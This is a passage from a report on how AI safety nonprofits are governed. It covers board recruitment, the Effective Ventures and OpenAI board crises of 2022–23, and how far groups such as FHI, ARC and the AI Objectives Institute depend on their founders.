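Wise and Gooen found that boards often lack the choice of good candidates that much of this advice assumes, and that the main difficulty is finding people who are both suitable and willing. They want more experienced professionals in effective altruism to consider board service, and suggest that people volunteer directly to organisations they support or join a directory of candidates. They also suspect that organisations put too little effort into the search. Most spend less time recruiting a board member than hiring an employee, which is sensible given the hours each will work, but a board member may one day cast the deciding vote on the chief executive.

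Without an open search, the chief executive and current board members usually ask people they know, who are likely to share their friends, assumptions and perhaps funders. An advertisement can reach a retired finance director or a charity lawyer whom nobody on the board has met. It can also attract people the board would have been too shy to approach. When One for the World, a charity that encourages people to pledge donations, held an open search, more than 20 applicants met its standard. Some were so impressive that the charity wouldn't have expected them to say yes if asked.

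One argument against recruiting outsiders is that they rarely give enough time. Organisations told Wise and Gooen that they would like to look beyond the usual candidates, but that people with weaker ties to effective altruism were less willing to do the work. Outsiders also have more to learn. A new member of Redwood's board who had never heard of AI control would need many hours of reading before they could question Shlegeris usefully, and might defer to him in the meantime, which would be worse than having an insider who argues with him.

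One for the World's search doesn't answer this objection, because people who meet a standard when they apply may not still be reading the board papers two years later. But the objection is mainly about willingness, which a board can test. It can state the expected hours in the advertisement, ask finalists to criticise one of the organisation's plans, and invite the best of them to a few meetings before they join. A one-year first term makes it easy for either side to end the arrangement if the member loses interest.

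A board that runs an open search can still choose an insider, after comparing them with people it wouldn't otherwise have considered. A board of five could have one or two members from outside the field and still have enough people who know the research well. The search will take staff time, which is hard to justify at a three-person project but easy at an organisation about to spend $10 million a year.

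## What happened when boards had to use their power?

Most boards in this field rarely have to do more than comment on plans and approve budgets, so there is little evidence of how they cope in a crisis. The two best-documented cases are Effective Ventures and OpenAI. In November 2022, Effective Ventures, then the fiscal sponsor of several AI safety groups, lost a major donor to bankruptcy, and its volunteer board members had to run the organisation themselves. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive and agreed to take him back four days later. Tasha McCauley was on both boards during these events.

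### A fiscal sponsor without a chief executive

Effective Ventures started in 2011 as a legal home for two small projects. By November 2022 it housed about a dozen, with a combined budget of more than $100 million. The projects included GovAI, 80,000 Hours and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Its British and American charities had separate boards.

Each project had a head, but neither charity had a chief executive, so decisions that affected a whole charity went to its board. That was reasonable for two small projects, but nobody changed it as the number of projects grew. Board members worked more hours than those at most nonprofits, but they had so many projects to oversee that each got little supervision. They also had few specialists to consult. The only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022 and covered the British side.

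On 11 November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Effective Ventures had received about $27 million from FTX and its foundation that year and was counting on millions more. Some of its projects had already spent money that the foundation had promised but not yet paid. Nick Beckstead, who was on both of Effective Ventures' boards, was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and the philosopher William MacAskill, who was on the British board, was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's grantmaking fund.

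The British charity reported the problem to its regulator eight days after the bankruptcy, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). The charity set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 it still held from FTX and obtained legal protection from the National Crime Agency in case the money was the proceeds of crime. The Commission opened a formal inquiry on 19 December.

Meanwhile, the boards had found that a committee of volunteers couldn't make decisions fast enough. They appointed Howie Lempel as interim chief executive of the British charity in November 2022 and Zach Robinson as interim chief executive of the American one in January 2023. The appointments cut the number of main decision-makers from seven to two, but the board members still met for an hour twice a week for many months. At that rate, each would spend more than 100 hours a year in meetings alone, over four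 times the minimum Wise and Gooen suggest for all of a member's board work.

On their lawyers' advice, the charities also restricted what staff and board members could say in public about FTX. Creditors were likely to demand money back, and a careless remark by one project could have hurt all the others. But for months, donors and staff heard very little from the people who knew most. The charities loosened the policy in February 2023 but explained the change badly, and some staff stayed silent for longer than they had to.

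### Four board members, one vote

Beckstead and MacAskill recused themselves from decisions about FTX. After the collapse, FTX was relevant to much of the board's agenda, whereas a recusal like this normally removes one or two votes on a single item. MacAskill had to stay out of many decisions that weren't directly about FTX, because the effects of its collapse were important background to them. He eventually left because he couldn't contribute enough. He had stayed that long partly because the search for new members was slow.

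The problem was worse on the American board. In April 2023, Robinson, Nicole Ross and Beckstead announced in *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* (2023) that Rebecca Kagan had resigned and that Robinson and Eli Rose had joined. Robinson remained interim chief executive, and Rose worked at Open Philanthropy. Without the new members, the board would have been Beckstead and Ross, and only Ross could have voted on FTX.

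Even with four members, the board was short of votes. Robinson and Ross were both employees of Effective Ventures. Suppose the board had to decide whether to pay for employees' personal lawyers in a dispute over FTX money:

| Board member | Conflict | A decision about staff | A decision about FTX | A decision about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zach Robinson | Employee | Withdraws | Votes | Withdraws |
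| Nicole Ross | Employee | Withdraws | Votes | Withdraws |
| Nick Beckstead | Former head of the FTX Foundation | Votes | Withdraws | Withdraws |
| Eli Rose | None on these two subjects | Votes | Votes | Votes |
| Votes left | | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Rose would have decided the matter alone. The vote might have been valid, because some bylaws count members who withdraw as part of the quorum. But the law gives power to a board so that several people have to agree, and here one person would have held all of it.

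If the board had been deciding whether to ask Open Philanthropy to pay for the lawyers, Rose would have had a conflict too, and nobody could have voted. Michael Plant, commenting on the announcement, pointed out that the other three members had also worked for Open Philanthropy, and called this "a conflict of interest nightmare". No public record shows that the board ever faced a vote that only one member could cast. Its members knew the board was too small and were looking for more people. A fifth member would have helped only if that person had no tie to the staff, FTX or the main funder.

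The announcement said that Kagan disagreed with the boards' strategy. She gave her own reasons a year later in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (Kagan, 2024). She objected to how the boards and the leaders of effective altruism had acted before and after the collapse. In her view, some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and then taken no interest in reforms or investigations. She had planned to write about this when she resigned, but decided that doing so would require a great personal sacrifice and change nothing.

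A board member who keeps losing the argument can do little except keep arguing or leave. Leaving lets outsiders know that something is wrong. In this case, it also meant that a board with few members to spare lost one who wanted an independent inquiry with public results.

### The investigation, the repayment and the closure

The two charities hired a law firm, Mintz, to investigate their relationship with FTX. Mintz interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including the heads of its projects, had known about the fraud. Legal fees for this and related work came to more than $750,000, not counting staff time.

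Effective Ventures published that conclusion but none of the detail, because the detail could have exposed people who had spoken in confidence and weakened its legal position. Kagan considers the investigation too narrow because it dealt mainly with the charities' legal exposure. A commenter on her post made the same criticism but later thought the investigation had probably covered somewhat more. Outsiders don't know exactly what Mintz looked into.

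Boards that expect a lawsuit need a frank investigation to learn what happened, and their lawyers will want to keep it confidential. Staff and donors need an investigation they can read about, and one investigation can rarely meet both needs. Effective Ventures decided against paying for a second because so much about FTX was already public and because people with new information would want their identities protected.

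Waiting for the results also delayed other decisions. The American board said it would not decide whether to remove any member over FTX until Mintz had finished investigating. Mintz finished in September 2023, ten months after the collapse. In the end, Beckstead and MacAskill resigned.

In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced that it had agreed to pay the FTX bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was $4.2 million. The charities also announced that all their projects would become independent over the next one to two years.

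Most of the projects wanted to leave. As long as they shared a legal entity, a claim arising from one project's donor could take money from all of them, and rules that suited a grantmaker could hinder a training programme. Separate boards could also give each project more attention. The heads of Effective Ventures thought that the projects would do about as much good on their own, although running their own finance and legal work would burden the smaller ones.

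The Charity Commission reported in May 2024 that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's money after the collapse, and that it had found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX funds. Its judgement deserves weight because it had used its legal powers to obtain documents from the trustees and other parties.

The Commission was less impressed with how the charity had worked before the crisis. Until October 2022, a month before FTX's bankruptcy, new trustees didn't have to declare potential conflicts of interest. Nobody had trained trustees to recognise a conflict, and it wasn't always clear whether Beckstead and MacAskill were acting for the charity or for FTX's foundation. The charity had financial rules but didn't always follow them, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The Commission also warned other charities that conflicts are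 more likely on a board with few members.

Everyone who had been on either board at the time of the collapse had left by October 2024. In February of that year, *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* (Gledhill, 2024) announced that McCauley, Claire Zabel and Ross were leaving. All three had wanted to leave earlier, McCauley and Zabel about a year earlier, but had stayed to help the charities through that period and to find successors. A commenter who helped choose the new members explained that it was hard to recruit people for so much work at an organisation that was closing. He had agreed to accept candidates who weren't ideal in every respect so that the existing members could leave.

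The boards achieved most of what they needed to. The charities stayed solvent, repaid the money and spun off their projects in an orderly way. GovAI, for example, became independent and kept growing. Much of the evidence about how the boards did this comes from people who worked at the charities, and Kagan, who saw the first months from the inside, is much more critical.

### OpenAI dismisses its chief executive

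OpenAI is a special case because its nonprofit board controls one of the most valuable companies in the world. It began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors, with a cap on their returns, and the nonprofit's board kept control. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's purpose of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, even when this conflicted with investors' interests.

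In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president. On 17 November the other four, McCauley, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Altman. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told him on a video call, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

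The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but gave no examples. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft, the largest of them, offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission.

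The first to sign was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had earlier told the board about problems with Altman's management. Sutskever signed too. Many employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. On 21 November the board agreed that Altman could come back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, leaving D'Angelo as the only remaining member of the four who had dismissed Altman.

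### What the former board members and the company say

Toner gave a fuller explanation in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Two executives had also given the board examples of what they considered dishonest and manipulative behaviour. The four members told almost nobody except their lawyers in advance, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

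OpenAI relies on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board commissioned after Altman's return. The company published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct didn't oblige it to dismiss him. It also found that the board had acted quickly, without warning the people most affected, without a full investigation and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The board hadn't expected the dismissal to destabilise the company, according to the review. When Toner gave her account, Bret Taylor, the new chair, cited the review's findings in response and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject.

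Both accounts say that the board no longer trusted Altman. They differ over whether it had good enough reasons and whether those reasons concerned safety. A board that can't rely on what the chief executive tells it about safety processes has a safety problem, even if it has no evidence that a particular product is dangerous. But WilmerHale's points about procedure are hard to dismiss. The board needed Murati and Sutskever to support it for longer than a weekend, and its one-line explanation gave other staff almost no reason to do so.

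Reid Hoffman's advice was to tell a chief executive about the board's doubts and set a deadline for resolving them. This would have produced a fairer process, but it assumes the chief executive will answer honestly and not interfere with the board. If Toner is right about Altman, he would have used the time to get rid of his critics. Outsiders can't settle this without the documents, and the public has only a summary published by one side and an interview given by the other.

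### OpenAI's board since 2023

NTD reported that Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors from outside the company who were current or former heads of large organisations.

In October 2025, after a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* quotes a list of the Foundation's eight board members at the time of the restructuring, which includes Altman. Of the eight, only D'Angelo had taken part in Altman's dismissal.

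The board has grown since then. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed the chief executives of two financial companies, Nubank and BNY, to its own board and the company's. On 9 September it added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. According to the Foundation's announcement, he votes on its board and sits on its Safety and Security Committee, but is only an observer on the company's board.

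*OpenAI Report Card* (2026) counts only two of the Foundation's 11 board members who aren't also on the company's board, Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The agreement with California required the Foundation to appoint another such member within a year, and it met that condition by appointing Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The report expresses doubt that the other nine can put the nonprofit's purpose first while also governing a company that is trying to increase its value for investors.

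Foundation board members who also sit on the company's board are better informed and less likely to learn about a new product from Twitter. But the overlap leaves only two of the 11 members able to vote against the company's interests without a conflict, which is too few to dismiss anyone.

Boards may not need to dismiss a chief executive to exercise control. OpenAI's safety committee has the final say on whether the company releases a new model, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a republished TechCrunch report. Blocking a release would anger investors and perhaps staff, but it wouldn't leave the company without a leader, so the committee could use this power more easily than the old board could dismiss Altman.

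When he was appointed to OpenAI's board, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry in general, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they could verify. Two months later he said of AI companies' work on improving their algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Sitting board members rarely disagree so publicly. Doing so makes his views plain to staff and regulators but doesn't give him more votes.

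### Why legal power wasn't enough

Nobody seriously disputed that either board had the right to make its decisions. WilmerHale accepted that the OpenAI board could dismiss Altman, and the Charity Commission found that the trustees of Effective Ventures had met their legal duties in protecting the charity's money.

OpenAI's board could remove Altman at once, but it couldn't make anyone work for the person it chose to replace him. The company's value lay largely in people who could move to Microsoft within days. If the four members had refused to give in, they would have controlled a company with computers, debts and few researchers, while most of its former staff did similar work elsewhere with no nonprofit board above them. It is hard to see how that would have served the nonprofit's purpose, unless a long interruption would itself have made AI safer.

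Effective Ventures' boards faced no rival for control, but they lacked time, full-time managers, lawyers and members who could vote. They had legal authority to settle with the FTX estate but could make little use of it until somebody had worked out how much of the money each charity held. Although they could have kept the projects together, their control would have been worth much less if the projects' heads and donors had stopped cooperating. The boards chose to let the projects leave before that happened.

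Both boards also explained themselves badly, with very different results. Effective Ventures lost a lot of trust by staying silent, but it had time to recover because staff could carry on with their own projects. OpenAI's staff had to choose a side over a weekend, with only one sentence of explanation from the board. They knew Altman well but hardly knew the outside board members.

### What a 20-person organisation can learn

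The founder of a small AI safety nonprofit might leave with half of the researchers and the main funder's support, even though the organisation has no shareholders and no technology giant is likely to offer jobs to its entire staff. Before voting to dismiss its chief executive, a board should therefore have somebody who has agreed to run the organisation from the next morning, an explanation that a lawyer has approved and that staff will find believable, and a plan for who calls the main funder. In an organisation with 20 employees, two board members could talk to each of them in a day or two, which OpenAI's board could never have done with 770.

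Whether a board should act in secret is harder to judge. If it consults senior staff first, the chief executive will probably hear about it within hours. If it consults nobody, it may misjudge how staff will react, as OpenAI's board did even with two senior executives among its sources. Usually it is better to raise the problem with the chief executive and give them a chance to answer. A board that suspects fraud or expects somebody to destroy records has a good reason to act before telling the chief executive, but it should still check whether the people who complained in private would support the decision in public.

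The table of votes above is worth copying. A board can list a few foreseeable decisions, such as dismissing the chief executive, handling a dispute with the main funder or responding to a legal claim over a donation, and count the members who could vote on each. If any decision has fewer than two eligible voters, the board needs another member now, because Effective Ventures found that few people want to join during a crisis. New members should declare their conflicts before they join, and the board should ask about conflicts again at every vote.

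The financial lesson is that an organisation shouldn't spend a grant before it arrives, even when the donor seems rich and friendly. Checking a donor's background is sensible, but it probably wouldn't have uncovered the fraud at FTX, because that required better access to the company's books than any charity had. An organisation can, however, control how badly it would suffer if it lost the money or had to pay it back.

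Most small groups could not afford an investigation on the scale of Mintz's, which cost about a tenth as much in legal fees as MIRI spent in all of 2025. A board could instead ask an outside lawyer to answer two or three specific questions, and agree at the start on what it will publish. The full report might have to stay confidential, but a short account of what the lawyer examined and found would spare staff some of the guessing that followed the Mintz investigation.

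A fiscally sponsored group's main risk may come from an unrelated project under the same sponsor. GovAI and BlueDot faced restrictions on what they could say and the threat of legal claims because they shared two charities with projects that had very different donors and public profiles. The head of a sponsored project can ask who runs the sponsor full-time, which other projects it houses, and whether one project's money could be used to pay another's debts. If the answers are vague, the project may be better off moving elsewhere before anything goes wrong.

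## How much do these organisations depend on their founders?

Founder dependence is the degree to which an organisation would lose its money, direction, staff and reputation if its founder left. It has several causes, which don't always occur together. For example, a group might keep all its researchers after its founder left but lose its main grant.

### Five causes, and how to spot them

Funders often back a person before there is much of an organisation to judge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who shared his interest in humanity's long-term prospects. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), written by a researcher who worked there from 2006 until it closed, reports that the Oxford school Martin paid for supplied 60% of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016. FHI's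 income grew substantially after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. An outsider can ask whether anyone except the founder has ever won a large grant. If a major funder renews its support after a change of leader, that is better evidence of trust in the organisation than any statement about it.

The research agenda may also be the founder's own. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of published work on hiring in the field, points out that new founders usually need credibility to get funding and mostly earn it through research, so many leaders are likely to be former researchers. Papers are public, so anyone can count how many of the important ones the founder co-wrote. Another sign is whether the organisation has ever changed direction because of somebody else's idea. Redwood Research has, since its work on AI control grew largely out of Ryan Greenblatt's answer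 to a funder's question. Its founders dominate its board, but it seems to depend on them less for ideas.

Some staff join mainly to work with the founder. One sign of this is a team page full of the founder's former students and co-authors. A better sign is which staff leave in the year after the founder leaves, although a researcher who goes to an AI company might have gone anyway.

Unwritten knowledge is the cause of founder dependence that is hardest to see from outside. A founder may be the only person who remembers why a funder said no, or what an AI company promised over the phone. Published policies, reports signed by several people and a deputy with real authority are signs that the knowledge has spread. FHI gave little weight to structure and process and held very few planning meetings, and Sandberg thinks it partly failed to reorganise as it grew. But the person who knows how everything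 works isn't always the founder. Tanya Singh, who held senior operations jobs at FHI, sometimes worked 22 hours a day. When she left in 2022, the university replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

Finally, founders often choose the board. Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists five board members, the same five people who founded the institute in 2014. One of them, Anthony Aguirre, is its chief executive, so only his co-founders can dismiss him. A friendly board makes it less likely that anyone will ask what would happen without the founder, or act on the answer, though it doesn't itself make the organisation depend on the founder. Old Form 990s show which board members joined in the founder's time and how long they have stayed.

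A founder's long absence tests several of these causes of dependence at once. If a founder takes six months' leave and the organisation still hires people, wins grants and publishes research, it probably depends on the founder less than it appears to from outside.

### How many founders are still in charge?

As of late 2026, founders (including co-founders) run 11 of the 14 organisations in the table below. Each organisation's start date is when its work began, even if that was inside another body.

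| Organisation | Started | Approximate age | Founder in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 2023 | 3 | Marius Hobbhahn |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | About 2023 | 3 | Eric Gastfriend, with Brad Carson as president |
| METR | 2022 | 4 | Beth Barnes |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | 4 | Adam Gleave |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | 4 | Dan Hendrycks |
| ALTER | 2022 or earlier | 4 or more | David Manheim |
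| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | 5 | Paul Christiano |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | 5 | Buck Shlegeris |
| MATS | 2021 | 5 | Ryan Kidd |
| AI Objectives Institute | 2021 | 5 | None; Peter Eckersley died in 2022 |
| Rethink Priorities | 2018 | 8 | Marcus Davis |
| GovAI | 2017 | 9 | None; Allan Dafoe left |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | 12 | Anthony Aguirre |
| MIRI | 2000 | 26 | None; Eliezer Yudkowsky chairs the board |

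Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group that works on AI policy.

Nine of the 11 founder-led organisations are about five years old or younger, so it isn't surprising that their founders are still there. The list also leaves out groups that closed after losing a founder, so it can't show how well AI safety organisations survive such a loss.

An organisation can depend more on a founder than on its chief executive. Losing Yudkowsky, for example, might harm MIRI more than losing its chief executive would. At Redwood, by contrast, one co-founder has already replaced another as chief executive.

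### What research on founders has found

Writers on nonprofits use the term "founder's syndrome" for the trouble a powerful founder can cause. In *Rediagnosing Founder's Syndrome* (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2013), Elizabeth Schmidt sorts complaints about founders into four kinds: the founder treats the organisation as personal property, can't delegate, won't leave gracefully, or clings to the original vision.

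Most later writers start from Block and Rosenberg's 2002 study. *Toward an Understanding of Founder's Syndrome* surveyed Colorado nonprofits about their governance and compared those run by founders with the rest. Founder-led organisations tended to have smaller budgets. 31% of them limited board members' terms, against 49% of the others, and 80% held board meetings at least quarterly, against 87%. In both groups, three quarters of respondents named the executive director or the board chair as the most influential person at meetings, but those at founder-led organisations were more likely to name the executive director.

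Other results favoured the founders. Their organisations were more likely to have reviewed their mission in the past year, to get full participation at board meetings and to send out the agenda in advance. Block and Rosenberg nevertheless concluded that there was "considerable truth to some of the rumors and stories about founder's syndrome". Schmidt thinks the results were inconclusive.

Schmidt is probably right. The gap in term limits is large and fits the idea that founders face weaker formal checks. But small organisations often have fewer written rules whoever runs them, and the founder-led ones had smaller budgets. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations. The results do make it hard to argue that founders' boards generally neglect their work.

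In 2013, Schmidt could find no other study that had looked for empirical evidence of founder's syndrome in nonprofits. Much of the writing since then consists of single cases and practical advice. *When Founder's Syndrome Is Used for Personal Gain* (Fernsler, 2021) describes an executive director who had an affair with a subordinate. The board asked him to resign but let him name his successor, and he nominated that subordinate. The case shows that a leader can still influence a board that has asked him to resign, though one extreme case can't show how common such deference is.

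Cathy Barr, who wrote a guide to the subject with Susanna Kislenko, told Carleton University in 2025 that founders sometimes deliberately keep board members from learning what a board should do. She also said that board chairs are commonly afraid to discuss succession, even with founders who are 80. She was drawing on her experience as a practitioner, not on measured rates. Most AI safety founders are much younger, but their chairs may find it just as awkward to ask who would take over.

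Nonprofit World (2011) cites a more sympathetic view, Stephen Block's argument that the tenacity with which founders get an organisation through its early years can later stop it from changing. Schmidt replies that these failings aren't unique to founders. Lawrence Small, who ran the Smithsonian Institution during its crisis in the mid-2000s, was accused of grandiosity and poor delegation, but he had arrived long after it was founded. In a 2010 Stanford survey, slightly more than half of companies couldn't have immediately named a successor to their chief executive.

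Schmidt wants boards to make up for a founder's weaknesses before they consider removing the founder. She gives the example of Greg Mortenson, whose charity built schools in Pakistan and Afghanistan. He had to repay $1 million after an inquiry into the charity's finances. To her, the evidence suggested that he was a bad manager, not a criminal. She thinks his board should have hired people with the skills he lacked before the scandal. Several AI safety groups have done something similar by appointing a president or chief operating officer to work with the founder. This helps with management but does little to reduce dependence on the founder's research ideas.

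### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI closed on 16 April 2024 with its founder, Nick Bostrom, still in post. It was one of the most influential early centres for research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), and had about 40 staff at its peak just before the pandemic. Its dependence on Bostrom may have made the closure harder to prevent, but his absence can't have caused it.

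FHI's parent body, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it wouldn't renew the remaining staff's contracts. This wasn't for lack of money, as Open Philanthropy had given FHI £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. FHI never spent much of it, which Sandberg blames on the freeze and the faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring.

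Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) staff blamed "administrative headwinds" in their closing statement. One administrator exchanged 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. The faculty complained that FHI's staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments and forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, so the faculty had to pay the bill. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

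A different director might have spent more time calming this dispute. Bostrom worked late into the night, his staff seldom disturbed him, and by all accounts he spent little time on relations with the faculty. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research before FHI's relationship with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but had set FHI back "administratively by about a year".

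In January 2023, Bostrom published an apology for an offensive email about race that he had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for FHI. Ough was told that when staff asked about the institute's future, the university refused to discuss it with them because this was a matter for the director. In August the university told Bostrom that it didn't consider him racist and that his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. A few months later, the faculty announced its decision about the contracts.

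FHI's dependence on Bostrom did the clearest damage during the suspension, because nobody else had the authority to negotiate. Senior staff thought the institute might be saved if Bostrom directed the research while a separate chief executive managed everything else, or if FHI moved to another part of Oxford or left the university. None of these plans worked out, and staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford.

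In the comments on Pablo's forum post *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), former staff disagree about the main cause of FHI's closure. Carrick Flynn, who had sent the 308 emails, wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty for four years as FHI's administrator, suspected that Bostrom's poor handling of that relationship contributed most. Each man saw only part of the story. Oxford has said very little in public, and its statement in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* thanks the researchers without explaining the decision. Bostrom says the university told him it didn't have the capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had nothing to do with it.

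Two comparisons help a little in judging whether Bostrom or the faculty was holding FHI back. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventionally academic centre in the same faculty, was still open after FHI closed, so the faculty could work with an institute that studied unusually large questions. GovAI, which had been FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It has since grown as large as FHI ever was, and Ó hÉigeartaigh is now on its board. Because GovAI left both Bostrom and the faculty, its success can't show which of them was the obstacle, but it does show that part of FHI could flourish without its founder.

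The faculty decided to close FHI, and an independent nonprofit with the same money would not have faced that decision. Bostrom's neglect of the relationship with the faculty probably made closure more likely, and FHI had very little chance of preventing it because it had no deputy with formal authority.

No new organisation replaced FHI. Toby Ord moved to AI governance work elsewhere in Oxford, Stuart Armstrong co-founded an AI safety start-up, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Bostrom continued writing and told Ough that the closure was a relief.

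### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano founded the Berkeley-based Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Its largest project, the evaluations team now called METR, separated from it in December 2023. Christiano then left to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. Jacob Hilton, a mathematician who had worked at OpenAI, became ARC's executive director, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*.

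ARC carried on with the theoretical research it was known for. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a visitor who spent two weeks there that December, notes its reputation for being unusually abstract. On ARC's blog, a person who first interned there in 2022 wrote that theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen. This is some evidence that the research hadn't stalled, though insiders have reasons to be optimistic about their own work and outsiders have no simple way to measure progress in theory.

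Christiano hadn't entirely left, however. He is one of five researchers credited with joint work on the same blog, along with Wilson Wu, Mike Winer and Victor Lecomte, who are all still at ARC. His departure therefore showed that ARC could manage without him in charge, but it was a much weaker test of whether ARC could manage without his ideas.

In 2026 Christiano came back as executive director, and Hilton became vice-president of research. Christiano planned to spend his first six months mainly on ARC's core agenda, which is to find explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour and use those explanations to detect and correct misalignment. He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, but that success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

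The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now depends on Paul Christiano more than it did in 2025, at least formally. It lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano, and one person in operations. He is executive director and president, and sits on the three-person board with Ben Hoskin and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood. Christiano used to be on Redwood's board, so he and Shlegeris have each helped to supervise the other's organisation. Christiano is also a technical adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so ARC doesn't have all of his time.

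METR has grown much larger than ARC and says Christiano is no longer affiliated with it. When it separated from ARC, it already had its own leader, Beth Barnes, and its own subject. This may explain why it could do without Christiano more easily than the theory group could, although it may simply have come to depend on another founder, Barnes, instead.

### The AI Objectives Institute

When a founder dies, the organisation has no time for a handover and can't consult them afterwards. Peter Eckersley, an expert on privacy and internet security, started the AI Objectives Institute with Sandberg to study how to steer the aims of AI systems, markets and other large systems towards human interests. The institute was holding joint meetings with FHI by November 2021. Eckersley died in September 2022, when it was about a year old.

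The entrepreneur Deger Turan agreed to lead the AI Objectives Institute, according to IAPP's *AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development* (2023). The institute set out its research plans in a white paper in February 2023, about five months after Eckersley's death. *Introducing the AI Objectives Institute's Research* explains that the institute's staff would use existing AI models on problems that combine social and technical questions. They had no plans for separate technical alignment research. The institute got its own nonprofit status in 2024, according to its donation page, *Ai Objectives Institute*. Colleen McKenzie later became executive director.

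The institute survived the sudden loss of its founder, Eckersley, and at least one further change of leader. It probably helped that his aim was broad enough for other people to interpret and that at least one other person had been involved from the start. The institute's own descriptions of its work don't show how much money or how many collaborators it lost, or whether Eckersley would have chosen the same projects. His successors still introduce it as the organisation he founded, so it seems to still benefit from his reputation.

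### When dependence may be worth accepting

A founder's judgement may be the main thing donors are paying for. ARC is pursuing a particular theory of how to make AI safe, and Christiano has spent years deciding which parts of it are worth trying. Without him, a capable manager could keep ARC paying salaries and publishing papers even if nobody knew which problem to work on next. ARC might then serve its purpose better by closing, helping its researchers find other jobs and giving any unrestricted money to another charity. A board can therefore have a duty to close an organisation that could afford to continue.

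A successor may also be hard to find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that when an organisation can't hire a new leader, a researcher may take over out of duty. The organisation then looks fine from outside but has a reluctant manager and one fewer researcher. The paper's evidence is only anecdotal, and it says nobody has systematic data on how scarce leaders are.

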